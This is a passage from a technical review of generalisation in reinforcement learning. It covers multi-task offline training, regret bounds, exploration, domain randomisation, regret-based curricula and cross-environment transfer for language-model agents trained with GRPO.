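For each training task, the researchers recorded a team at regular intervals while it learned, so the data included both clumsy and skilled play. They then trained a single policy on the recordings from all the tasks. The policy received no task label and had to infer the task from the agents' observations. Each training batch contained equal amounts of data from every task. When each batch came from a single randomly chosen task instead, test return in RWARE fell by about 37%, even though the set of tasks was the same.

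Each score is a team's return divided by the return of a team trained directly on the same task, so a score of 1 means the two did equally well. With all the training tasks, the three methods averaged about 0.54 in RWARE and 0.72 in LBF. Dividing these averages by the gains suggests that training on one task gave roughly 0.1 in RWARE and 0.55 in LBF. The gain in RWARE was therefore so large partly because the score after training on one task was so low.

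The policy could behave differently in different tasks. Two robots in a medium-sized warehouse spread out and searched quickly. With 32 robots, a number not used in training, the main danger was a collision, which ends the episode, so robots that had finished their deliveries moved to a corner, out of the way.

In LBF, the test return of one method fell as tasks were added, possibly because its recordings contained too little unskilled play. Returns also tended to level off after a certain number of tasks. Each result comes from only three training runs and uses the best checkpoint of each run, which would inflate the test returns if the test tasks were used to choose it.

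In RWARE, they also varied the amount and quality of the data. The table sets these results beside those from Procgen.

| Change in the recordings | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen: more levels, same number of steps | Little change | Rises | Shrinks |
| Procgen: ten times as many steps, same levels | Rises slightly | Rises slightly | About the same |
| RWARE: more tasks | Falls | Rises | Shrinks |
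| RWARE: five times as many steps, same tasks | Rises | Levels off | Widens |
| RWARE: only the most skilled third of the recordings | Rises | Rises marginally | Widens |

Adding more or better data from the same tasks mainly improved the policy's performance on those tasks. Training on more tasks improved its test return, even when the extra variety made the training tasks harder to learn.

In RWARE, increasing the network from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters raised both training and test returns. In the other three environments, which are easier, the benefit stopped at smaller sizes. Earlier work that trained the same kind of model on single tasks found the smallest of these sizes to be best, so a large network may be worthwhile only when there are enough different tasks to learn from.

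### A bound based on the nearest training task

Hidaoui and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for these results. Suppose the policy's regret is at most ε in every training context, and L is a Lipschitz constant that holds for every policy. Then, in any test context c,

regret in c ≤ ε + 2L × (distance from c to the nearest training context).

The proof compares c with its nearest training context, c′. Moving the best policy for c to c′ lowers its performance by at most L times the distance between the two contexts. In c′, that policy outperforms the trained policy by at most ε. Moving the trained policy from c′ to c lowers its performance by at most another L times the distance. Adding the three amounts gives the bound.

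For example, suppose L is 0.6 for a robot arm working on tables of different friction, and the arm's regret is at most 0.05 on every training table. If the lowest training friction is 0.5, the arm's regret on a table with friction 0.3 is at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.29. Adding a training table with friction 0.35 lowers this limit to 0.11, as long as the arm's regret on the new table is also at most 0.05.

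In this account, more training tasks help by reducing the distance to the nearest one, and larger networks help by reducing ε. The result bounds regret, although the paper describes it as a bound on the generalisation gap.

The bound does not explain why larger networks raised test return but more data did not. Extra recordings raised training return in RWARE, so they should have reduced ε, as larger networks did. This does not contradict the bound, which is only an upper limit, but something other than these two terms must account for the difference.

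The limit on regret is also far too loose to predict a return. If L comes from the simulation lemma, the limit exceeds the highest possible return even for tasks that differ only slightly. Two warehouses with different layouts differ greatly wherever a shelf blocks a robot's way in one but not in the other. Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge that their smoothness assumption may fail when tasks differ abruptly in structure.

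They could not calculate the true distances between tasks, so they described each task by two numbers, such as the numbers of shelves and robots, and measured the distance between these descriptions. As they added training tasks, the distance between the test tasks and their nearest training tasks fell. This is weak support for the theory, because adding a training task can never increase that distance, whether or not the task is useful.

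### Copying the recordings or improving on them

The two offline studies have conflicting results on behaviour cloning, which learns to copy the recorded actions. Offline reinforcement learning methods instead estimate the value of each action and are designed to improve on the recorded behaviour. In Procgen, Mediratta and colleagues found that behaviour cloning beat every offline reinforcement learning method they tested on both training and new levels, although it did worse than PPO, which learned by playing the game.

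When the recordings mixed expert play with play that was half as good, all the methods had similar gaps on average, and behaviour cloning got the best test return because it learned the training levels better. With expert recordings, transformer-based methods came close to behaviour cloning on the training levels but fell further behind on new ones, so its advantage over them on new levels came partly from a smaller gap.

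Hidaoui and colleagues report that the offline reinforcement learning methods, Oryx and CQL-Sable, performed best. The table gives their test returns after training on all the tasks.

| Environment | Oryx | CQL-Sable | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE | 0.587 ± 0.054 | 0.620 ± 0.066 | 0.415 ± 0.050 |
| SMAX | 0.73 ± 0.012 | 0.89 ± 0.027 | 0.88 ± 0.01 |
| Connector | 0.852 ± 0.002 | 0.668 ± 0.018 | 0.775 ± 0.004 |
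| LBF | 0.803 ± 0.026 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.797 ± 0.030 |

The best method in each environment was an offline one, but its lead in SMAX and LBF was well within the margin of error. Neither Oryx nor CQL-Sable beat behaviour cloning in every environment. Oryx did clearly worse than behaviour cloning in SMAX, and CQL-Sable did clearly worse in Connector and LBF. Someone choosing one method in advance would therefore have less reason to reject behaviour cloning than the paper suggests.

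Hidaoui and colleagues think the studies disagree because the Procgen recordings contained only expert play, which is ideal for copying. This explanation doesn't account for the mixed recordings, on which behaviour cloning also did best. It also fits poorly with Connector, where most of the recordings were of expert play and Oryx still did better. However, the multi-agent data probably covered a wider range of skill, because it came from the whole course of training, while the mixed Procgen data came from only two versions of each agent.

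The type of task may matter too. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) concludes that offline reinforcement learning has the advantage when rewards are sparse or the data are noisy. Behaviour cloning did worst on RWARE, where rewards are sparse because a robot gets one only for a completed delivery, and the data are noisy because the recordings vary most in quality.

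Another possible explanation for the disagreement is the design of the network. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that adding recordings from other tasks made several offline methods with small networks perform worse, by more than half on a simulated humanoid. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* reports that performance across many Atari games improved with network size after some changes to how the agent learns values, including treating value estimation as a classification problem. Hidaoui and colleagues also used classification, but this change improved Oryx by only about 8% and CQL-Sable hardly at all, so it cannot explain much of the disagreement. Running both sets of methods on the same recordings would be a better test of these explanations.

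### Exploring the same environments more widely

An agent can also gain variety from a fixed set of environments by visiting more of each one. With 500 CoinRun levels, Cobbe and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights and covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles. All of them raised the test score, but making agents act more randomly during training raised it more. (Those agents also trained for twice as long as the ones with penalised weights.)

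Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways exploring could help. They call a state reachable if some sequence of actions could lead to it from a training environment's starting state. For the robot arm, a new cup position is reachable if the arm can push the cup there, but a new table colour is unreachable because none of the arm's actions can change it.

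If the test starts in states that the agent can reach during training, the agent could have practised everything it will face. In ordinary training, however, the agent stops visiting other states once it has found a good route. A policy that was optimal in every reachable state would be optimal in such a test, even if it had merely memorised the best action for each state.

Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN agents on 40 starting states in a small four-room grid, where the positions of the doorways and the goal varied. The agents acted at random at first, then gradually less so, over the first 50,000 steps in some runs and over all 500,000 in others. Every step stayed in the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which DQN learns. One test changed only where the agent started and which way it faced, so the agent could have reached its states during training. Another test also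 moved the doorways to new positions, which made its states unreachable during training.

Longer exploration raised the return in both tests and hardly affected the training return, so the gap narrowed because test performance improved. The benefit lasted only while varied experience made up enough of the training data. When training continued to a million steps without further exploration, the test return began to decline. Agents that sampled each stored state-action pair equally often kept improving and ended with higher test returns, though their training returns were lower.

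It is less obvious why exploring helps with unreachable states. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates one reason with a cross-shaped grid, where the agent has to reach the centre. Each of the four training environments has a different background colour and starts the agent on a different arm of the cross. The direct route therefore runs in a different direction for each colour. An agent that always takes it can succeed in training by learning which colour goes with which direction, but that rule doesn't help when the background is a new colour.

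The agent can also move between neighbouring arms. If it does this during training, it has to walk to the centre from every arm against every colour, so the colour no longer predicts the right direction. This adds no environments, but the agent's data now resemble what it would get from 16 combinations of colour and arm instead of four.

The proposed method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent then tries to solve the task from wherever it ends up, and learns only from this second phase. On the cross, Explore-Go learned more slowly than ordinary PPO but reached a similar training return and did much better with new colours. On Procgen, test return seemed to improve in three games, fall slightly in two and stay about the same in 11. The exploratory steps use up part of the training budget, and in many games they may not have led to new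 states.

Adding exploratory data can also make DQN's value estimates less accurate. DQN estimates the value of an action partly from its own estimates for the next state. After a random step into an unfamiliar state, it may rely on its estimate for an action it has never tried there. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding random steps to the replay buffer in the four rooms raised the test return slightly but made the estimated values less accurate.

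Explore-Go largely avoids this problem because the agent plays on from the new state and sees what happens. In the same experiment, it had a low value error and a much higher test return than either ordinary DQN or DQN with random steps. It also improved test returns with several other learning algorithms, mostly in tasks that require reaching a particular state. The experiments do not fully separate the effect of accurate values from that of wider exploration.

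### Varying the physics

More levels from the same generator give an agent a larger sample of the same distribution. Widening the range of friction or gravity changes the distribution, which can lower the training return. *CARL* (2021), which introduced the CARL library, reports that learning became harder in its experiments as the context varied more. Agents did well in new contexts from the training distribution but failed in contexts outside it.

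Training on a wider range of environments can shrink the gap without raising test return much. Suppose an agent trained at a single gravity setting scores 0.9 there and 0.5 across the test range, while an agent trained on the whole test range scores 0.6 in both training and testing. The gap falls from 0.4 to zero, but only 0.1 of that comes from higher test return, and the other 0.3 comes from lower training return. Domain randomisation has the same trade-off.

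Showing the agent the context, such as the strength of gravity, can recover some of the performance it loses when contexts vary. *CARL* reports that this could make training easier and improve generalisation, since the agent no longer needs a single compromise policy for all gravity settings. But in their later work with the CARL library, Benjamins and colleagues found that simple solutions were not enough when the contexts varied in complex ways.

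The context also has to describe something useful, which a Procgen seed does not. Showing the seed to the agent might even widen the gap by making the training levels easier to recognise and memorise. Benjamins and colleagues suggest that where no meaningful measurement is available, agents could learn their own description of the context from experience, so that environments requiring different behaviour get different descriptions.

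## How the choice of training distribution changes the gap

An experimenter who trains an agent in a simulator can usually choose the training distribution p. Setting p equal to the test distribution q removes the shift part of the gap but, as in the gravity example, it may do so mostly by lowering the training return. A new p helps only if it produces a policy with a higher test return. The experimenter often doesn't know q, so the methods below differ mainly in what they assume about it.

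### Domain randomisation

In domain randomisation, the designer chooses a range for each parameter. For every episode, the simulator draws new values from these ranges, usually uniformly. The agent maximises its average return, R(π, p), and the designer hopes that the ranges include the test environments.

Scores in simulation may not show the need for randomisation during training. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a policy trained and tested without randomisation that survived 95% of simulated runs, compared with 91% and 94% for two policies trained with it. On the real bicycle, policies trained without randomisation caused strong vibrations and immediate falls.

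Widening the training range helps up to a point. *AffordSim* (2026) tests real robots that learned in simulation to put a banana on a plate. They learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the question of how wide to make the training range is the same. In every test, the banana's position varied within a 10 cm window.

| Range of positions in training | Demonstrations | Success of the best policy | Average success of four policies |
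|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 300 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 cm | 300 | 30% | 18% |
| 15 cm | 675 | 40% | 25% |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 50% | 30% |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 40% | 28% |

The first increase came from variety alone, since the number of demonstrations stayed the same. The later increases may partly reflect the extra data. Each policy had only ten trials per setting, so the best policy's drop at 30 cm reflects a single failed trial. Still, more than doubling the data brought no further improvement.

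Training on too wide a range of environments can make a policy cautious. Suppose a robot arm can't sense how heavy a cup is. A gentle grip scores 1 on light cups and 0 on heavy ones, while a firm grip scores 0.7 on both. If 20% of the training cups are heavy, the gentle grip has the higher average, 0.8, so the agent learns it. If a wider range makes 40% of them heavy, the gentle grip averages 0.6, so the agent learns the firm one. In a kitchen where every cup is light, the wider range has lowered the agent's return from 1 to 0.7.

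*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports this pattern for a walking robot. The robot's error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s after training with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. *ARSTAG* (2026) tests background randomisation in a simulated screw-grasping task. Randomisation lowered success from 87.5% to 72.5% when the test used the normal background, but raised it from zero to 77.5% when the test background varied.

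Wide ranges also make learning harder, because many of the environments may be too difficult for an untrained policy to learn anything from. *Physical AI* (2026) describes automatic domain randomisation, which starts with narrow ranges and widens each one when the policy performs well enough within it.

### When randomisation transfers in theory

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) treat the simulator as a set of environments that includes the real one. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return over the set and bound that policy's regret in the real environment.

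Some policy may have a regret of at most C in every simulated environment, for example by testing the friction first and then acting accordingly. If so, the policy with the highest average return has an average regret of at most C. Regret is never negative, so if the simulator has M equally likely environments, that policy's regret in any one of them is at most MC.

With continuous parameters, the probability of drawing exactly the real environment is zero. The bound becomes C/ν plus an allowance for how much returns vary among environments close to the real one, where ν is the probability of drawing one of those environments. For example, if the real friction is 0.7 and "close" means within 0.05, a uniform range from 0.5 to 1 gives ν = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so C/ν is 5C. Widening the range to between 0 and 2 gives ν = 0.05 and raises C/ν to 20C. Widening the ranges of three parameters fourfold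 would multiply C/ν by 64. A designer should therefore choose a range that includes the real value but is no wider than necessary.

To find C, Chen and colleagues construct policies that learn about their environment as they act. For a finite set of environments, the resulting bound grows roughly with the square root of the episode length H, so the loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. No policy can improve on this growth rate in general. If every pair of environments differs clearly in at least one state and action, the agent can quickly identify which one it is in, and the bound grows only with powers of log H.

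These results require a policy with memory and an agent that can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. A robot that breaks a cup while testing its weight violates the second condition, and when that condition fails, the regret can be proportional to H. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) adds that all known bounds for domain randomisation assume, at a minimum, a finite number of actions, whereas most robots can apply any force within a range. The theory also leaves out the difficulty of finding the best policy, which is one of the main drawbacks of randomising over a wide range.

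### Minimax regret

Under uniform sampling, an agent spends as much time on environments it has mastered as on those where it still has much to learn. In unsupervised environment design, a "teacher" algorithm chooses the training environments, often called levels, for a "student" agent. Domain randomisation is the special case in which the teacher chooses levels uniformly at random.

A teacher that looked for the lowest return would choose impossible levels. Regret avoids this problem because even the best policy scores nothing on an impossible level, so the student's regret there is zero, as *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) points out. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) sets out the objective and its guarantee. The teacher looks for the level with the highest regret, and the student tries to make that regret as low as possible:

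minimise over π: max over c of [J*(c) − J(π, c)].

If the student and teacher reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the student has a minimax-regret policy. Its regret then cannot exceed the minimax value under any test distribution over the levels available to the teacher, so the trainer does not need to know how often each level will occur.

This protection can lower the average return. For example, if the goal in the three-step corridor is invisible and is on the right in 90% of training episodes, domain randomisation teaches the agent always to go right. This scores 0.9 on average but has a regret of 1 when the goal is on the left. The minimax-regret policy goes left or right with equal probability, so it scores 0.5 in training and under every test distribution. If the goal is always on the left in testing, domain randomisation has a gap of 0.9 and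 the minimax-regret policy has none.

### Estimating regret

The teacher rarely knows the best achievable return, so practical methods use substitutes:

- PAIRED trains a second agent on the same levels and subtracts the student's average return from the second agent's best.
- Positive value loss measures how far the student's results exceed its own predictions, ignoring the times when they fall short.
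- MaxMC, which *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) lists alongside positive value loss, replaces the best achievable return with the highest return the student has had on the level.
- Learnability, for tasks that end in success or failure, is s(1 − s), where s is the student's success rate. It is highest when the student succeeds half the time.

The scores that teachers use in place of true regret, such as positive value loss and learnability, can all be wrong. If outcomes are partly random, an optimal policy will sometimes get a higher return than predicted, so its positive value loss is above zero although its regret is zero. A solvable level on which the student always fails has the highest possible regret but a learnability of zero. The minimax guarantee applies to true regret, so it does not cover a teacher that uses a substitute.

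Prioritised level replay (PLR) draws random levels, stores those with high scores and trains on them again. Its robust version trains the student only on the stored levels, and *TRACED* (2025) credits this with better generalisation than ordinary PLR or domain randomisation. ACCEL also makes small changes to stored levels, such as moving an object, and keeps the results that score highly. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that random search becomes less effective in larger environments, where hard but useful levels are more difficult to find.

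### Biased beliefs about hidden parameters

A curriculum changes how often each context appears in training, which can mislead an agent that has to infer a hidden context. Suppose 10% of the tables in the test kitchens are slippery, but the curriculum raises this to 50% in training because the agent's regret is higher on slippery tables. A cup slips during the first lift with probability 0.6 on a slippery table and 0.2 on a rough one.

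After a slip in a real kitchen, the probability that the table is slippery is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18) = 0.25. In training it was 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. If moving fast scores 1 on rough tables and 0 on slippery ones, and moving slowly scores 0.6 on both, the agent learns to move slowly after a slip, because moving fast averages only 0.25 in training. In a real kitchen it still moves slowly after a slip and averages 0.6, although moving fast would average 0.75.

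The same thing happens in Chen and colleagues' model, where the training distribution serves as the policy's prior over the real environment. The bias disappears if the agent observes the context, and it shrinks as the agent gathers evidence during an episode. A trainer who knows how often each hidden value occurs in testing could let the teacher choose only the visible features of each level and draw the hidden ones at those frequencies.

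### Do regret curricula beat uniform sampling?

In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) compared 14 ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. Eight parameters, such as slope, stair height and gap width, described each terrain. The policies could not see the terrain. Every method got five training runs and, on a given robot, the same number of training steps. The table shows success rates on types of terrain that no policy had trained on, such as regular stairs and trenches.

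| Method | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the full range | 52.5% | 30.2% | 20.4% | 22.3% | 9.9% |
| Uniform, but at 10% difficulty | 55.4% | 38.6% | 23.8% | 28.3% | 8.0% |
| Uniform, with difficulty varying from 0% to 100% | 58.5% | 42.5% | 27.4% | 34.2% | 11.8% |
| Robust PLR | 55.1% | 38.3% | 24.1% | 37.0% | 10.2% |
| ACCEL | 57.5% | 45.1% | 33.4% | 38.3% | 17.1% |
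| PAIRED | 50.4% | 37.3% | 10.0% | 27.1% | 14.9% |
| Terrain curriculum | 58.9% | 45.8% | 27.7% | 42.8% | 11.9% |

Robust PLR and ACCEL had higher averages than full-range uniform sampling on all five robots, but much of this advantage may come from avoiding levels that are too hard. Varying the difficulty without estimating regret beat robust PLR on four of the five. ACCEL starts from easy levels, so the fairest comparison is with uniform sampling at 10% difficulty, which it beat on all five robots. On random terrain at 25% difficulty, however, ACCEL did worse than training only on the easy levels for three of them. Choosing levels by estimated regret therefore seems to have helped more with unfamiliar kinds of terrain than with the kind used in training.

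The terrain curriculum comes from ordinary robotics practice and uses no regret estimate. It makes the terrain harder when at least half of the robots succeed and easier when they fall well short of the distance they should have covered. The curriculum was the best method or statistically indistinguishable from the best in 13 of 20 combinations of robot and test set, compared with 11 for ACCEL and none for full-range uniform sampling.

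Policies trained with uniform sampling failed even on random full-difficulty terrain, their own training distribution. Training on the test distribution (p = q) is therefore not always the best way to raise R(π, q), because an agent may learn more from easier levels. These rankings apply to one learning algorithm and one training budget, and the policies on Go1 and Barkour were still improving when training stopped.

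### Choosing a few training contexts

All these methods train one policy for the whole family. Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, instead train separate policies in a few contexts and use the best of them in each test context. To choose the training contexts, they assume that a policy's return falls in a straight line with distance:

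J(π, c′) = J(π, c) − θ |c − c′|,

where π is the policy trained in context c, and θ is the slope.

Suppose a robot arm has to lift cups that weigh between 0 and 1 kg, with all weights equally likely. Each policy is trained on cups of a single weight, scores 0.9 at that weight, and loses 0.6 per kilogram of difference from it.

| Training weights | Average distance to the nearest | Average test return |
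|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | 0.25 kg | 0.75 |
| 0 and 1 kg | 0.25 kg | 0.75 |
| 0.5 kg, then 0.83 kg | 0.17 kg | 0.80 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 kg | 0.125 kg | 0.825 |

Two policies trained at the extremes do no better than one trained in the middle. The third row shows the best second weight after training at 0.5 kg. Choosing one context at a time, as Cho and colleagues do, can therefore be slightly worse than choosing both together, but it lets the trainer learn from each result.

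Training sometimes goes badly, so it is important to learn from results. If the policy trained at 0.75 kg scored only 0.7 there, the pair in the last row would average 0.74, less than a single good policy trained at 0.5 kg. Cho and colleagues therefore use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and its uncertainty, to estimate how well training will go in each untried context. They then pick the context with the largest potential improvement over the existing policies.

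The tests covered 12 control tasks from the CARL library, each in 100 contexts that varied one physical parameter from 0.1 to 10 times its normal value. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single policy that observed the context averaged 0.70, and 100 policies, each trained and tested in its own context, averaged 0.81. The method, which selects the contexts to train in, averaged 0.90 with only 15 policies. Reusing a policy from a nearby context can beat training a new one because some training runs fail. But 15 randomly chosen contexts averaged 0.89, so nearly all of the improvement came from having several policies to choose from rather than from how the contexts were selected. These scores are achievable only if the trainer can tell which policy is best in each test context.

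The straight-line assumption doesn't allow for some contexts being harder than others. Zhou, Cho and Wu (2026), in *Structure Detection for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, split a policy's return in a new context into three parts, which depend on the policy's quality, the context's difficulty and the distance between the training and test contexts. If all the policies are about equally good, difficulty doesn't affect which training contexts to choose. The best choice then minimises the average distance to the nearest training context, which is a clustering problem. Their method checks whether the results so far fit this pattern and uses the Gaussian process if they don't.

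With three parameters varying at once, this method scored only 29% on a scale where random selection scores 0% and the best possible step-by-step selection scores 100%. The earlier method scored 12.5 percentage points lower. The scale also magnifies small differences. On a crop-management task, the range from 0% to 100% covered returns from only 0.2198 to 0.2214.

### Extending one context to its neighbours

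Sometimes the trainer has data from only one context but knows the equations that govern the others. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, use these equations to estimate what would have happened in nearby contexts.

Many learning algorithms estimate Q(s, a, c), the expected discounted return in context c from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The Bellman equation sets Q equal to the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of Q at the next step. The context-enhanced Bellman equation has the same form but replaces the true rewards and transitions with linear approximations around the training context c₀.

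When transitions are deterministic, each recorded step can be converted into a step for the context c₀ + Δc:

new next state = s′ + (∂s′/∂c) Δc

new reward = r + (∂r/∂c) Δc + (∂r/∂s′)(∂s′/∂c) Δc.

The last term is there because a different next state can also change the reward.

For example, suppose a cup slides at 1 m/s on a table with friction 0.5, and the simulator advances 0.02 seconds per step. Friction slows the cup to 0.902 m/s after one step. Each extra unit of friction would slow it by another 9.8 × 0.02 = 0.196 m/s, so with friction 0.6 its speed would be 0.902 − 0.0196 = 0.8824 m/s. This result is exact because speed depends linearly on friction. If the reward is minus the square of the new speed, the formula gives −0.7782 for friction 0.6, while the true value is −0.7786. Doubling the change in friction roughly quadruples this error, from 0.0004 to 0.0015.

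Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in Q likewise grows with the square of the distance from the training context, if rewards and transitions change smoothly. They confirmed this in a small grid world. The proof also requires a low discount factor or a policy that hardly reacts to the state. For a frictionless pendulum with γ = 0.99, it holds only if the action changes by no more than about 0.01 for each unit of change in the state. The proof therefore has little relevance to most of their larger experiments, which used that discount factor.

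Those experiments compared the method with ordinary training in one context and with domain randomisation over nearby contexts. Both the generated steps and the randomised contexts were within 0.1 of the training context. The new method generally matched randomisation without collecting any data from other contexts, and both usually beat ordinary training. In one task, ordinary training could not learn anything because the reward was the product of the context and the agent's position, and the training context was zero, so the reward was always zero.

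The advantage did not always hold when the test environment differed more from the training environment. Ordinary training did best on a pendulum more than about 1.6 times as heavy as the one used in training. It also did best when a simulated cheetah trained to run at a speed of 2 had to run faster than 2.6, and when gravity changed in a cart-pole task.

The approximation can also fail in nearby contexts if behaviour changes abruptly, as when a cup stops sliding or a foot touches the ground. The generated steps start only from states the agent visited in the training context, so they may miss situations that arise only in other contexts. The method also needs an observed context and derivatives of the physics. Someone who can calculate these derivatives can often simulate the other contexts directly, so the method is most useful when the data come from a real machine that would be expensive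 to rebuild.

### What each choice requires

| Method | What it assumes about the test contexts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | The chosen ranges include them | Caution and harder training as the ranges widen |
| Regret curriculum | The teacher can generate them, at any frequency | Possibly a lower average return, and extra computation to score levels |
| Several single-context policies | The trainer can list them and pick a policy for each | A separate training run for each policy |
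| Context-enhanced Bellman equation | They are close to the training context, and the physics is smooth | Errors that grow with the square of the distance |

Domain randomisation and regret curricula also need a simulator that can produce new environments on demand. Usaratniwart and colleagues consider a trainer who has only a few training environments and can get only a total score from the others, for example because a client's network is confidential. Their method trains policies with many different reward functions and keeps adjusting the reward function to raise the scores in the other environments. In their simulated control tasks, it performed about as well as domain randomisation with full access to both sets of environments. The method needs many rounds of training, and the trainer needs a third set of environments to measure the gap.

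## The gap for language-model agents trained in interactive environments

A language-model agent trained in an online shop and tested in a household has to use different commands, read different kinds of observation and draw on different knowledge. A designer can prepare a robot for smoother tables by lowering the friction in its simulator, but can't turn a shop into a household by changing a setting. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes such changes in an environment's rules from adding tasks under the same rules, and argues that the performance of language-model agents often collapses when the rules change.

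The contextual MDP can describe such a family, but only loosely. The environments share their actions and observations because both are text, although a command that works in the shop may have no meaning in the house. The context is a label, such as "shop" or "house", and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two labels. This rules out the bounds that multiply a distance by a Lipschitz constant. The bound for verifiable rewards does not help either, since it covers only new prompts from the training distribution.

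Before reinforcement learning, a language model is pre-trained on a huge amount of text about shops, kitchens and much else, so it often gets some reward in an environment where it has never practised. A test environment can therefore be outside the reinforcement-learning distribution but well covered by the pre-training text. This is why researchers usually compare a trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning.

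### Easy and hard tasks in the same environment

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in five text environments.

| Environment | Task | Main commands | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Buy a product that fits a description | Search, click | 3,930 |
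| SearchQA | Answer questions using a search engine | Search, answer | 4,000 |
| TextCraft | Make items from ingredients, as in Minecraft | Get, craft | 444 |
| ALFWorld | Do household chores | Go to, open, take, heat, clean | 2,420 |
| BabyAI | Find and move objects in a grid world | Turn, move, pick up | 810 |

They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The scores below are averages over eight attempts at each test task, on a scale from 0 to 100.

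They first split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones, according to how well the original 7B model did on them. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the 7B model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5, which was 10.6 points below its score of 88.1 on easy test tasks. A copy trained on the hard tasks scored 81.4 on them. Most of the 10.6-point gap therefore reflects the difficulty of the hard tasks, and only about 4 points come from training on easy tasks instead of hard ones.

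The same comparison matters even more in SearchQA. The model trained on easy questions scored 85.8 on easy questions and 21.1 on hard ones, a drop of almost 65 points. But the copy trained on hard questions scored 27.0 on the hard ones, only 5.9 points higher than the model trained on easy questions.

Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones, which they say gives the best results in most cases. This order had the highest overall score in five of their ten combinations of model and environment.

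### Moving to a different environment

They then trained each model in one environment and tested it in all five. The table shows the 7B model's scores and both models' average gains in the other four environments.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Gain elsewhere, 7B | Gain elsewhere, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – | – |
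| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.7 | +6.3 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 | +4.7 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 | −0.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 | +4.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 | +1.4 |

On average, the 7B model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in each of the others. The 3B model gained 50.7 and 3.3. (These averages come from the individual scores. For the 3B model trained on SearchQA, the published overall gain of 4.56 points is wrong, since the five scores give 7.37.)

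The largest improvement elsewhere was on WebShop after training on SearchQA, which raised the 7B model's score by 18.5 points. Before this training, the model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar. Afterwards, it searched for the key details and was better at picking them out of the results. Training on WebShop, however, raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1 points. A measure of distance between the two environments could not have predicted both results alone, because distance is the same in both directions.

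The worst result came when the 7B model was trained on BabyAI and tested on WebShop, where its score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues blame BabyAI's list of valid commands, which the model came to depend on and the other environments do not provide. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

They also suggest that ALFWorld is hard to transfer to because it accepts only exact commands and gives little feedback, answering every invalid command with "Nothing happens." But they compare the environments on five properties, including these two, and ALFWorld and TextCraft have identical entries for all five. Models trained elsewhere gained 4 to 6 points on average in TextCraft and lost about 1 point in ALFWorld, so these properties are not enough to predict transfer.

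### Why a gain is not a smaller gap

A model can improve in unfamiliar environments while its generalisation gap grows. Before training, the 7B model scored 26.6 in ALFWorld and averaged 40.1 in the other four environments. After training in ALFWorld, it scored 92.0 there and averaged 43.2 in the other four. The ALFWorld score minus the average of the others rose from −13.5 to 48.8 points. Since all the scores come from test tasks, this difference is the shift part of the gap.

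The difference also depends on how hard each environment is, so a better standard is the score a model could have reached by training in the test environment. Four copies of the 7B model, each trained in one of WebShop, SearchQA, TextCraft and BabyAI, averaged 75.6 in their own environments, 35.5 points above the original model. Training in ALFWorld instead raised the average across those four environments by 3.1 points, about 9% of that gain.

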